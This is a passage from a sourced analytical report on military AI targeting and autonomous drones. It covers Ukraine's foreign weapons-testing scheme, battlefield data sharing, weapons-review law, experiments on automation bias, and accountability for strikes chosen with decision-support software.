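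A drone that picks out and attacks a person would be a more serious step, but the people in Zaporizhzhia were no safer with the drone aiming at an object. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that can recognise its target is safer than an unguided shell. But by the Ukrainian account, Russian operators sent this drone to a civilian petrol station and trained it to recognise propane tanks, so better recognition would have made it more likely to hit the tanks.

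The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern about reports of the deaths, according to the OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary. He had not confirmed the reports.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, with military recruitment centres among the targets. Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

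### Use by armed groups

Guterres told the Security Council that armed groups, as well as states, could get these capabilities. The price and availability of the parts support his claim. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers, and The Fourth Law's whole module costs less. ZIR trained its model on publicly available data and uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Russian volunteers and civilian engineers designed the first Molniyas in garages, before the government paid for mass production.

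Making the parts work together reliably is harder. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month, and Ukrainian developers keep retraining their software because Russia keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A small group would struggle to do this work, though it could copy or capture a working system.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an armed group using AI to choose or follow a target. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones in Iraq a decade ago, but people flew those drones and chose the targets. The Kargu-2 isn't an example either, because the panel described its use in an offensive by Libya's UN-recognised government against Haftar's forces. Guterres's warning about access is still plausible, partly because a group that didn't care whom it killed could manage with much cruder software than an army that has to tell soldiers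 from farmers.

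## When a war counts as a proving ground

An army that fires a new weapon in a war is not necessarily using the war as a proving ground, because it may have finished testing years earlier. Four marks help to tell the difference:

- The army puts a system to use before testing is complete.
- Somebody collects data from strikes to improve it.
- Engineers change the system while the war is going on.
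- The maker or the government uses its record in the war to sell or spread it.

Collecting data and changing the weapon are stronger evidence that a war is a proving ground than shortened testing or advertising, because any army in a hurry may cut testing short and arms makers have always advertised. An army that records what happened, alters the weapon and sends it out again is doing against real targets what engineers do at a test range.

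| Mark | Gaza | US operations | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before testing is complete | Partly. The army reportedly checked Lavender's accuracy during the war | Partly. Maven's detectors went to three war zones in the year the project began | Yes. The government exempts foreign firms' trials from its normal weapons tests |
| Strike data collected to improve it | Unclear | Partly. Palantir's system reportedly used past results to recommend weapons | Yes for battlefield video, less clear for the results of strikes |
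| Versions change during the war | Staff changed Lavender's threshold. Changes to the software are unclear | Companies revised Maven every 90 days during exercises. Changes during the Iran war are unclear | Yes. Makers often update drones every three months |
| Record used to sell or spread it | Yes for Israeli arms in general, unclear for targeting software | Partly. Officials cite the number of targets struck in Iran | Yes |

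An army marked "unclear" may still have engaged in the practice. Ukraine advertises its trials because it wants partners. Israel and the United States have less reason to describe theirs, so some of the contrast probably comes from how open each country is.

Some American forces also collect less data than they could. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. The chief technology officer of the navy's surface forces said they captured "minuscule percentages" of it, too little to train a model. The remark was about ships, not Maven.

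### The "Test in Ukraine" scheme

Brave1, a state-backed body that connects Ukraine's armed forces with arms developers, launched "Test in Ukraine" in July 2025. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies* that it invited foreign makers of drones, robots, electronic-warfare equipment and AI products. A company could send its product and train soldiers online, and the soldiers would then try it and report back. Artem Moroz of Brave1 said this would show companies "what is really working on the front line", according to Reuters' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025).

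Fast testing was part of Brave1's offer to foreign companies. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in August 2025 that in Ukraine "there's no need to wait months for testing permits" (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Brave1 program attracts 45 foreign firms to trial drones*). By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing, some on the battlefield, according to Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026).

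Companies can have a product evaluated away from the enemy, at an ordinary proving ground in conditions close to combat, and only some of them receive data from the front. Occam Industries, a British start-up, brought AI software for drones to Ukraine on European-made equipment. The software worked in early tests, but the equipment didn't suit the front, so Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers. Business Insider reported that the software was now on Ukrainian drones and headed for the battlefield.

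In June 2026 the government gave the scheme a legal basis. *Зміни, що вносяться до постанови Кабінету Міністрів України* (Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, 2026), a set of amendments to an earlier resolution, exempts the trials from the country's normal procedure for testing weapons. A military unit runs each trial if its commander decides to and both the command above it and the body responsible for innovation agree. The maker supplies the product free, and the unit may use it only for testing, so under these rules firing such a weapon at Russian troops counts as a test.

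The unit then writes a report, which normally covers the maker's claims for the product, the trial's findings and a recommendation on how Ukraine's forces might use it. After a trial in combat, the unit may leave out the claims, the findings or both, but not the recommendation. Although soldiers under fire can hardly take careful measurements, this means that combat trials, the most realistic kind, may leave the least detailed records. The maker's staff may help to record the results and fill in the technical sections. The report is not required to cover harm to civilians.

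A week after the government adopted these rules, Airbus's defence division signed a memorandum with Brave1 that will bring the division's technologies into the scheme, according to Airbus (2026).

### Sharing the battlefield data

Ukraine also offers partners the data they need to train targeting software. It has more than two million hours of combat drone footage and adds over five terabytes a day (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). Engineers can't do much with this footage until someone labels what is in it. Avengers Labs, a platform run by the defence ministry, holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle.

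The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that software trained on the frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no figure for false positives.

The ministry says the trained models are commonly used for terminal guidance and for drones that enter an area, find a target by themselves and act "in accordance with the mission logic". Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if it also attacks.

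When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, he called Ukraine's combat data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train ai*. On 12 March the government opened the data to partners through what Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called an experimental project, Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) reported. Developers submit their code to a secure platform, which trains their models without letting them copy the footage, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*.

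Steckler and Winter-Levy think this restriction gives Ukraine its leverage. A partner that had the footage could take it and leave, but one that has to keep coming back also gets new footage as the war changes. By the same reasoning, the archive will lose value when the fighting stops.

The United Kingdom became the first foreign government with access to Avengers Labs, under a partnership it signed with Ukraine in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* called the platform "a goldmine of battlefield data". *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, above all for technology that works without communications or satellite navigation. Ukraine anonymises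 the data and delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting.

Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source had told Janes Britain was considering the data for decision support and target identification. Other uses have less to do with the war. One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The UK Government plans to use it first at a defence site, to guard against protesters as well as spies, and says it could later protect airports and prisons.

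The name "Test in Ukraine" refers openly to testing, though officials from both countries speak mostly of partnership and innovation. The U.S. Commerce Department also tells American companies, in its *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, that the country offers a "rare chance to field-test weapons" in combat.

### The "combat-proven" label

Hrytseniuk told Business Insider that foreign companies that take part in the Ukrainian trials can then describe their products as tested there, and in some cases as "combat-proven". Buyers may come to expect such testing. Rozouvan's *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe* reports that Elliott Murphy of ADS, a British defence industry association, said companies would be asked whether Ukraine uses their technology and, "If not, why not?"

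Calling a war a proving ground can mean that a product worked well in combat or merely that somebody used it there. The difference is fairly easy to check for a missile interceptor, because the incoming missile either gets through or doesn't. It is harder to check for software that proposes people as targets, because a buyer would need to know how many of them were civilians, and the army that bombed them may not know.

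Israel's defence ministry applies the label to the whole industry. Israeli companies signed export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly 30% more than in 2024 and a record for the fifth year in a row. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026) attributed the demand partly to the "combat-proven performance of Israeli systems across all theaters of operation". Defence Minister Israel Katz saw an "unmistakable thread" between the army's battlefield achievements and the industry's export success. *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row* (Fabian, 2026) reports that Europe accounted for 36% of the total and that its demand stayed high despite sanctions over the war in Gaza.

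The yearly figures make the war's effect look less certain. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026), contracts rose from $8.6 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2022, before the Gaza war, an increase of 47%. They rose from $13.1 billion in 2023 to $19.2 billion in 2025, which is also 47%. Other countries have been raising their defence budgets too, as the head of Israel's export directorate acknowledged. (The ministry also says exports quadrupled in a decade, but by its own figures they grew to about 3.3 times their 2015 level.)

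These figures also don't show that Israel is exporting anything like Lavender or the Gospel. Missiles, rockets and air defence made up 29% of the total, observation and optical systems 22%, and intelligence, information and cyber systems 2%, or roughly $380 million. The ministry has no separate category for targeting software, which companies could sell under several of these headings or as part of a larger system.

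### Objections

Armies have always tried out weapons in war. Britain sent its first tanks into battle on the Somme in 1916, and Germany tested aircraft and bombing methods in the Spanish Civil War. If any war in which somebody uses a new weapon is a proving ground, Guterres said very little, and "have become" is wrong. But in 1916 the army's reports went back to a factory that took months to build a different tank. Ukraine runs a permanent scheme for admitting foreign products, keeps a labelled archive that grows every day, and lets companies abroad train software on it without sending anyone to the front. Earlier wars had some of this, but the interval between a battle and a changed weapon was longer.

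Another objection is that "proving ground" makes self-defence sound like an experiment. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that Ukraine "did not choose its role as a laboratory". It adopted onboard guidance because Russian jamming was bringing down its drones, and people would also have died if it had held a useful weapon back for another year of tests. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the phrase to accuse Ukraine, but it doesn't make the phrase inaccurate, because the four marks describe what an army and its suppliers do, not why. A farmer near the front runs the same risk from an untested drone whatever the motive for launching it. Need also explains why Ukraine shortens its tests much better than it explains why a foreign company wants a combat record to advertise.

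Field data may also make weapons more precise, which would protect civilians. It probably does improve object recognition. A detector trained on thousands of real tanks under snow, smoke and camouflage should confuse tanks with tractors less often than one trained on clean photographs. But the benefit depends on what the data contain. The Ukrainian ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones in its frames, but doesn't mention civilians or civilian vehicles. A model needs examples of these to learn the difference, though the archive may well include them. A model trained on data from trenches and tree lines may also work poorly in a crowded city.

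Data about objects are also easier to check than data about people. An analyst can usually tell from the wreck whether the software correctly identified a tank, but an army's record of the people it killed may only repeat the software's label. Even where precision does improve, the lessons come from early strikes that harmed people nearby.

### Software that changes between strikes

Most distinctively, the makers of these systems can change what the systems attack without changing any hardware. Shells from one production line are nearly identical, so an army that fires a thousand of them at a range learns a lot about the next thousand. But when engineers retrain a drone's detector, they produce a different detector, which may be better at finding tanks and worse at leaving trucks alone, and nobody will know until someone tests it. An update can also spread a new mistake to every drone of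 that type within days.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US military lawyers discuss an example in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. Engineers respond with a software update, perhaps within hours. Suppose the retrained model has learned to treat a large vehicle covered in tyres as a tank. It now finds the disguised tanks, but it might also attack a lorry taking old tyres to a dump. The old version would have ignored the lorry, so tests on that version could not have revealed the problem.

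Testing every version properly takes time. To be 95% confident that a detector makes a particular mistake in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, testers need about 300 independent trials without that mistake. Strictly speaking, they have to start again whenever the detector is retrained. They can run stored footage through the new version in minutes, which helps a great deal, but that footage won't contain a trick the enemy first used yesterday.

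Developers on Ukraine's platform train a model before anyone installs it on a weapon, so someone can at least test each new version before it is used. If a weapon kept learning in flight, no one would have a chance to test the updated model before the weapon used it.

### Weapons reviews

The main legal check on new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Ukraine, Russia and the United Kingdom, which are parties to the protocol, but Israel and the United States are not parties. Lieber Institute authors say that Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty as well. *Artificial intelligence and the article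 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) examines that question for weapons that use AI.

The United States reviews weapons under its own rules. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category, and they may then recommend limits on its use. These questions work better for a new kind of bullet than for a detector. A drone that recognises vehicles isn't inherently indiscriminate, but releasing it could still be unlawful in a town where it mistakes one minibus in twenty for an armoured car.

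US Army rules require a new review if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. That test is hard to apply to retraining. In the example of the tyres, the intended use is unchanged and the engineers expect the same effects, but the danger comes from effects they don't expect. Requiring a central office to review every retraining would lead the army to either fight with outdated software or ignore the rule. But if retraining never required a new review, lawyers could approve a first version and never see the software that soldiers use.

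The Lieber Institute paper recommends that the army move some of this work closer to the front. For example, headquarters could review a basic system once and let lawyers in the war zone review later changes. The paper also recommends a stricter definition of a substantial modification, including when retraining counts as one. The proposal would make reviews faster, but it would also put the decision nearer to commanders who need the update that day. Setting limits in advance on what engineers may change would partly address this problem. They could improve recognition of a tank without a new review, provided the software passed tests that included civilian vehicles, but adding a new category of target would always require another legal review.

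*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues for assessing such systems repeatedly, including after armies deploy them, on the grounds that many problems will appear only after a failure has harmed people. Repeated assessment would suit software that changes often, but it also means accepting that armies will discover some faults in war.

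Outsiders cannot easily tell whether reviews keep up, because Article 36 does not require states to publish them. Ukraine's rules on testing foreign weapons do not mention an Article 36 review, although Ukraine may carry one out under other rules. Calling a weapon's first use a trial should not remove the duty to review it, since Article 36 already applies when a state is studying or developing a weapon.

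Software that proposes targets raises a further problem because it may not count as a weapon. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* argues that systems such as the Gospel need review as "means of warfare" because they guide operational decisions. Even on that broad reading, a review of new software could miss an important change in settings. According to officers, Israeli staff lowered Lavender's threshold, which exposed more civilians to attack without anyone having to write, buy or retrain anything that a lawyer would recognise as new.

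## Whether algorithms shape or make the decision to kill

Guterres said that algorithms *shape* decisions about life and death. Some critics of military AI go further and hold that an officer who approves a computer's recommendation may no longer be deciding anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. Software now determines which targets people see.
2. People under time pressure rarely overrule it.
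3. Approval without real scrutiny is not human control.
4. So the decision to kill has in effect moved to the software.

The first two premises are factual, and the third is about what control means. The conclusion follows only when all three are true of the same system in the same army, so evidence about Israeli phone data can't make up for a lack of evidence about American drone footage.

### Which targets people see

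When software draws up a target list, the officer reviewing it can reject any name but can't consider people the software left off. The list can also shift a campaign towards the targets that are easiest to find. In Gaza, foot soldiers were easier to locate quickly than senior commanders, and they came to dominate the lists, according to RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. But the army had reportedly already decided to pursue junior militants, so the software was not the only cause.

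Long before AI, commanders chose targets from lists that other people had drawn up. In the Second World War, photo interpreters influenced which factories a bomber commander heard about, but they were not seen as making the decision to bomb. Many targets still come from sources other than algorithms, and it is not known what share of the targets US forces struck in Iran came from Maven.

The number of targets has changed most. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law of war allows an army to attack lawful targets but does not oblige it to, and armies have spared many partly because they couldn't find or strike them all. Software removes much of that limit, so destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking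 the law. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, presents this as a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding.

### Whether people overrule the software

Experiments have found that people sometimes accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They have also found the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it.

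*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden images of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

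Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since right and wrong advice were equally likely, the adviser must have contradicted the participant in about half of those rounds. If hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed, people switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

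The estimated chance of switching after AI advice also varied with knowledge of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short course may not solve the problem for an army, although the study only measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of teaching them.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the image, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18%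 for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. Each cadet did five of the easier rounds and had a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The published rate is based on nearly as many, 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer and there was nothing to change.

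The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This is sensible if the description is true. But if an army tells its staff that a program is 90% accurate, they may defer to it more than they should on any particular name.

People deferred to AI far more in a test that gave them less information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone war and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy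 fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. They had unlimited time to answer, so the cause was uncertainty more than time pressure. The researchers stress that they were not modelling real military procedures.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found the opposite in a setting much closer to a real targeting desk. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a military decision-support system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one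 study with clear limitations.

This is a serious problem for the second premise, but it doesn't refute it. Comparing approval rates for two sources doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. If soldiers approved 80% of the strikes that officers recommended and 70% of those that software recommended, they would trust the software less but might still approve most of its errors.

An algorithm's influence may also depend on what people can see for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers clips of about 20 seconds and asked whether they would shoot someone who might be holding a gun, a phone or a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference.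 The trainees could look at the person directly, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be inaccurate. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen. The position of an analyst looking at a score based on phone records is closer to theirs, because he can't see whether a man belongs to an armed group.

Advice can also change moral judgments, which matters for proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed it again after the adviser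 recommended protecting civilians. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, but the study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again.

### From the laboratory to a war

None of these experiments reproduces the pressure of choosing real targets month after month. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and no superior demanding more targets. Real consequences might make people more careful, but other differences probably make them less so. Researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, according to Defense One (2026). Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. The advice in the aircraft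 experiments was wrong half the time, and people have far more reason to stop checking a program that is right nine times out of ten.

The West Point experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. In Minab, for example, staff might have needed to notice that a building labelled in the military's records as a Revolutionary Guard facility was a school.

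In past accidents, people have trusted machines both too much and too little. In 2003, failures in the automated systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

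People might also fail to overrule software because their orders don't require them to check it, as the officers said of Lavender's lists in Gaza. Staff who follow such a policy may approve nearly everything without being psychologically biased towards machines. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if an army's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders. The second premise may therefore be true in some wars for a reason that better training of analysts wouldn't fix.

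### How long it takes to review 37,000 names

Review time adds up quickly under the figures +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender, which were 37,000 names and 20 seconds to review each one. The last column assumes each reviewer works ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Reviewers needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | about 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | about 22 |
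| 20 minutes | 12,333 | about 88 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | about 264 |

Reviewing each name for an hour takes 180 times as long as reviewing it for 20 seconds. Software can add names to the list without more staff, but people need time to review each one, so an army in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

It doesn't have to give in, since a large army could probably find 264 reviewers for two weeks. Even 1,000 strikes a day, for which Responsible Statecraft argues people can't verify enough targets, would take 100 people working ten hours each at an hour per target. Finding an hour's worth of independent evidence about each target is likely to be harder than finding the staff. The time needed also depends on the target. A reviewer may need only twenty seconds to recognise a missile launcher in a clear photograph, but would need longer to find out whether a man has lent his phone to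 his brother.

The calculation leaves out checks at other stages, such as the army's test of a sample of Lavender's selections and its separate estimates of civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But they say this in a footnote and cite only one newspaper report.

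A check at another stage makes up for a hurried review only if it covers the same question. Testing a sample shows roughly what share of the names are wrong, but not which ones. Counting the children in a house doesn't show whether their father is a fighter. To correct a mistaken identity, somebody has to recheck the evidence about that person.

### What counts as human control

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues for real human control so that people can act as moral agents in war and somebody bears responsibility for unjust violence. Formal approval serves neither purpose if the person gives it without thought.

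The rule of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also obliges attackers to verify their targets, so a signature alone does not satisfy the law. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that discussion of this duty has so far focused on human operators, especially how long they have to decide and what they know. But engineers and commanders also affect verification when they choose the software's data, test the software and set its threshold. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2025), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe the challenge as one of "distributed agency", in which people and machines share in the decision. They want training and practical guidance to help people assess an algorithm's output critically.

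The third premise could apply too widely, because nobody checks everything. A surgeon relies on a laboratory's blood test without repeating it, and we don't say the laboratory performed the operation. But the surgeon knows roughly how often the test fails, can order another one, and sees the patient afterwards. B., the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target, could stop a strike but had little basis for judging whether he should.

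A commander who lowers a threshold knows that more names will appear on the list, and can fairly claim to control the campaign. But the commander may never have considered a particular man on the list, and the rule of distinction protects that man as an individual.

The proportionality rule leaves even less room for automatic approval. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that relying too heavily on computer models could displace the contextual judgment the rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

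### Whether the decision has moved to the software

Even if all three premises are true, people have made many of the decisions that lead to a strike, such as where to set the threshold and how many civilian deaths to accept. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI makes statistical prediction easier but makes good data and clear human judgment more valuable. In an essay for Georgia Tech (2026), an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer similarly writes that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them.

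People can also choose targets badly without AI. In 2021, the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan and her colleagues examined more than 1,300 Pentagon documents and visited dozens of places that US forces had bombed. According to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, they found that the military routinely failed to distinguish civilians from combatants and rarely faced consequences for its mistakes. Khan described "an institutional acceptance of an inevitable collateral toll". It is therefore fair to compare software with the way armies actually chose targets before, not with perfect human judgment.

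More information could also save lives. Dobos and colleagues summarise the optimistic case, in which an object detector draws a soldier's attention to a weapon he would have missed, or helps him see that a supposed fighter is a civilian. They found no such benefit in their own experiment, but no harm from wrong labels either. The benefit also depends on how an army uses the information. If staff learn that a family is at home, they can wait for the family to leave, or they can approve the strike because the expected deaths are within the limit.

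Permissive rules may explain deaths in Gaza better than the software does, but software that adds targets increases the number of deaths those rules allow. If an army accepts up to 15 civilian deaths per target, attacks on 100 targets could kill up to 1,500 civilians within the rule, and attacks on 10,000 could kill up to 150,000. The longer list would be much less dangerous if the limit were zero.

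Shereshevsky says it is unclear whether, in an urban war between bitter enemies, armies without these systems would destroy less or would attack as widely as their human staff could manage. With Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, he has suggested stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision support. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that high-value targets would be difficult to define, and that the rule could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

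The fourth step therefore goes too far. In the process B. described, commanders set the policy, software applied it to a particular man, and B. approved the result without really judging whether the man was a fighter. Saying that B. made that judgment would be misleading, but it doesn't follow that the software made the whole decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* more accurately describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". "Shape" is usually a better verb than "make", though the software may shape a decision so heavily that the last person involved has little left to decide.

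### The algorithm as an alibi

If nobody properly judged whether a victim was a fighter, it may be hard to say who is to blame for the death. This is the problem behind Guterres's warning about AI as an alibi.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow popularized a version of this problem, which philosophers now call the responsibility gap. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits an atrocity nobody ordered or could have predicted. He argued that blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Since a just war requires somebody to bear responsibility for the people it kills, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

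The gap is narrower with decision support because a person still orders the attack. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran, who has taken part in deliberations about targets, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard the Gospel's recommendations, and that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks and the legality of an attack. If so, those people can be held responsible for the attack. Under existing law, commanders are liable for unlawful orders and for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to act on. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever software they use.

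The Foreign Service Journal (2026) agrees that the laws of war already account for bad orders and bad intelligence, but warns that AI could become a "permission structure" for killing, one that investigators might be unable to trace. This could do harm long before any trial. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people who defer to a machine feel less guilt about the outcome and may choose less carefully. Their experiment did not test whether this happens.

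Criminal liability is also hard to prove. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An analyst who saw a high score and honestly believed that the man was a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian, even if he was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

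Suppose an officer knows that 10% of the names on a list are wrong and approves 100 of them without checking. He should expect about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that he made none is less than 1 in 30,000, so he can be practically certain he has approved an attack on at least one person who is not a fighter. Yet he can say that any single victim had a 90% chance of being a fighter. A court that examines one strike at a time might accept this, but it would probably be less forgiving of a soldier who shot ten people knowing that one of them was a bystander.

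Software could make such cases either harder or easier to investigate. An article in JUSTICE warns that systems that can't explain their output comprehensibly might hinder investigations of military incidents. But a computer can record a person's score, the threshold that day and how many seconds an officer spent on the file. Investigators rarely have such a precise record when someone acts on a hunch. The army keeps those records, however, and may refuse to release them.

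Prosecutors may have a better chance of proving recklessness against senior officers than against an analyst. Someone has to permit staff to adopt a list without examining the intelligence behind it. If that person knew how often the list was wrong, the permission is evidence that they chose to take the risk, and prosecutors don't need to explain why the software gave any particular man a high score.

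## How states answered in New York and Geneva

Guterres accused nobody by name on 24 November 2026, so no delegation had to respond to an accusation, and a government that didn't mention his remark about proving grounds was not denying it. The speeches still show which parts of his warning governments were willing to repeat. Three days earlier, a conference in Geneva had ended without opening negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which made clear what governments would accept as law.

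News agencies mostly covered their own country's ambassador, so their coverage can't show whether Israel, Iran or the Palestinian delegation replied. The most useful statements from the United States, Britain, France and Ukraine come from the Council's debate on AI in September 2025, 14 months before Guterres spoke. These governments may have changed their positions since.

### Agreement about human control

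China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also make conflicts escalate, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, Fu also says states must ensure that AI always remains under human control, a remark the English account omits. Guterres's principle was specifically about the use of force, but Fu made his remark right after mentioning risks from AI itself, so he may have meant AI in general more than an officer approving a strike.

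Fu also said that the time between receiving information and acting on it has become much shorter. He argued that governments should show more restraint the more urgent a situation is, so that diplomats have time to work. Pakistan similarly warned that AI in military operations leaves less time for human judgment and raises the risk of "unintended escalation", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026).

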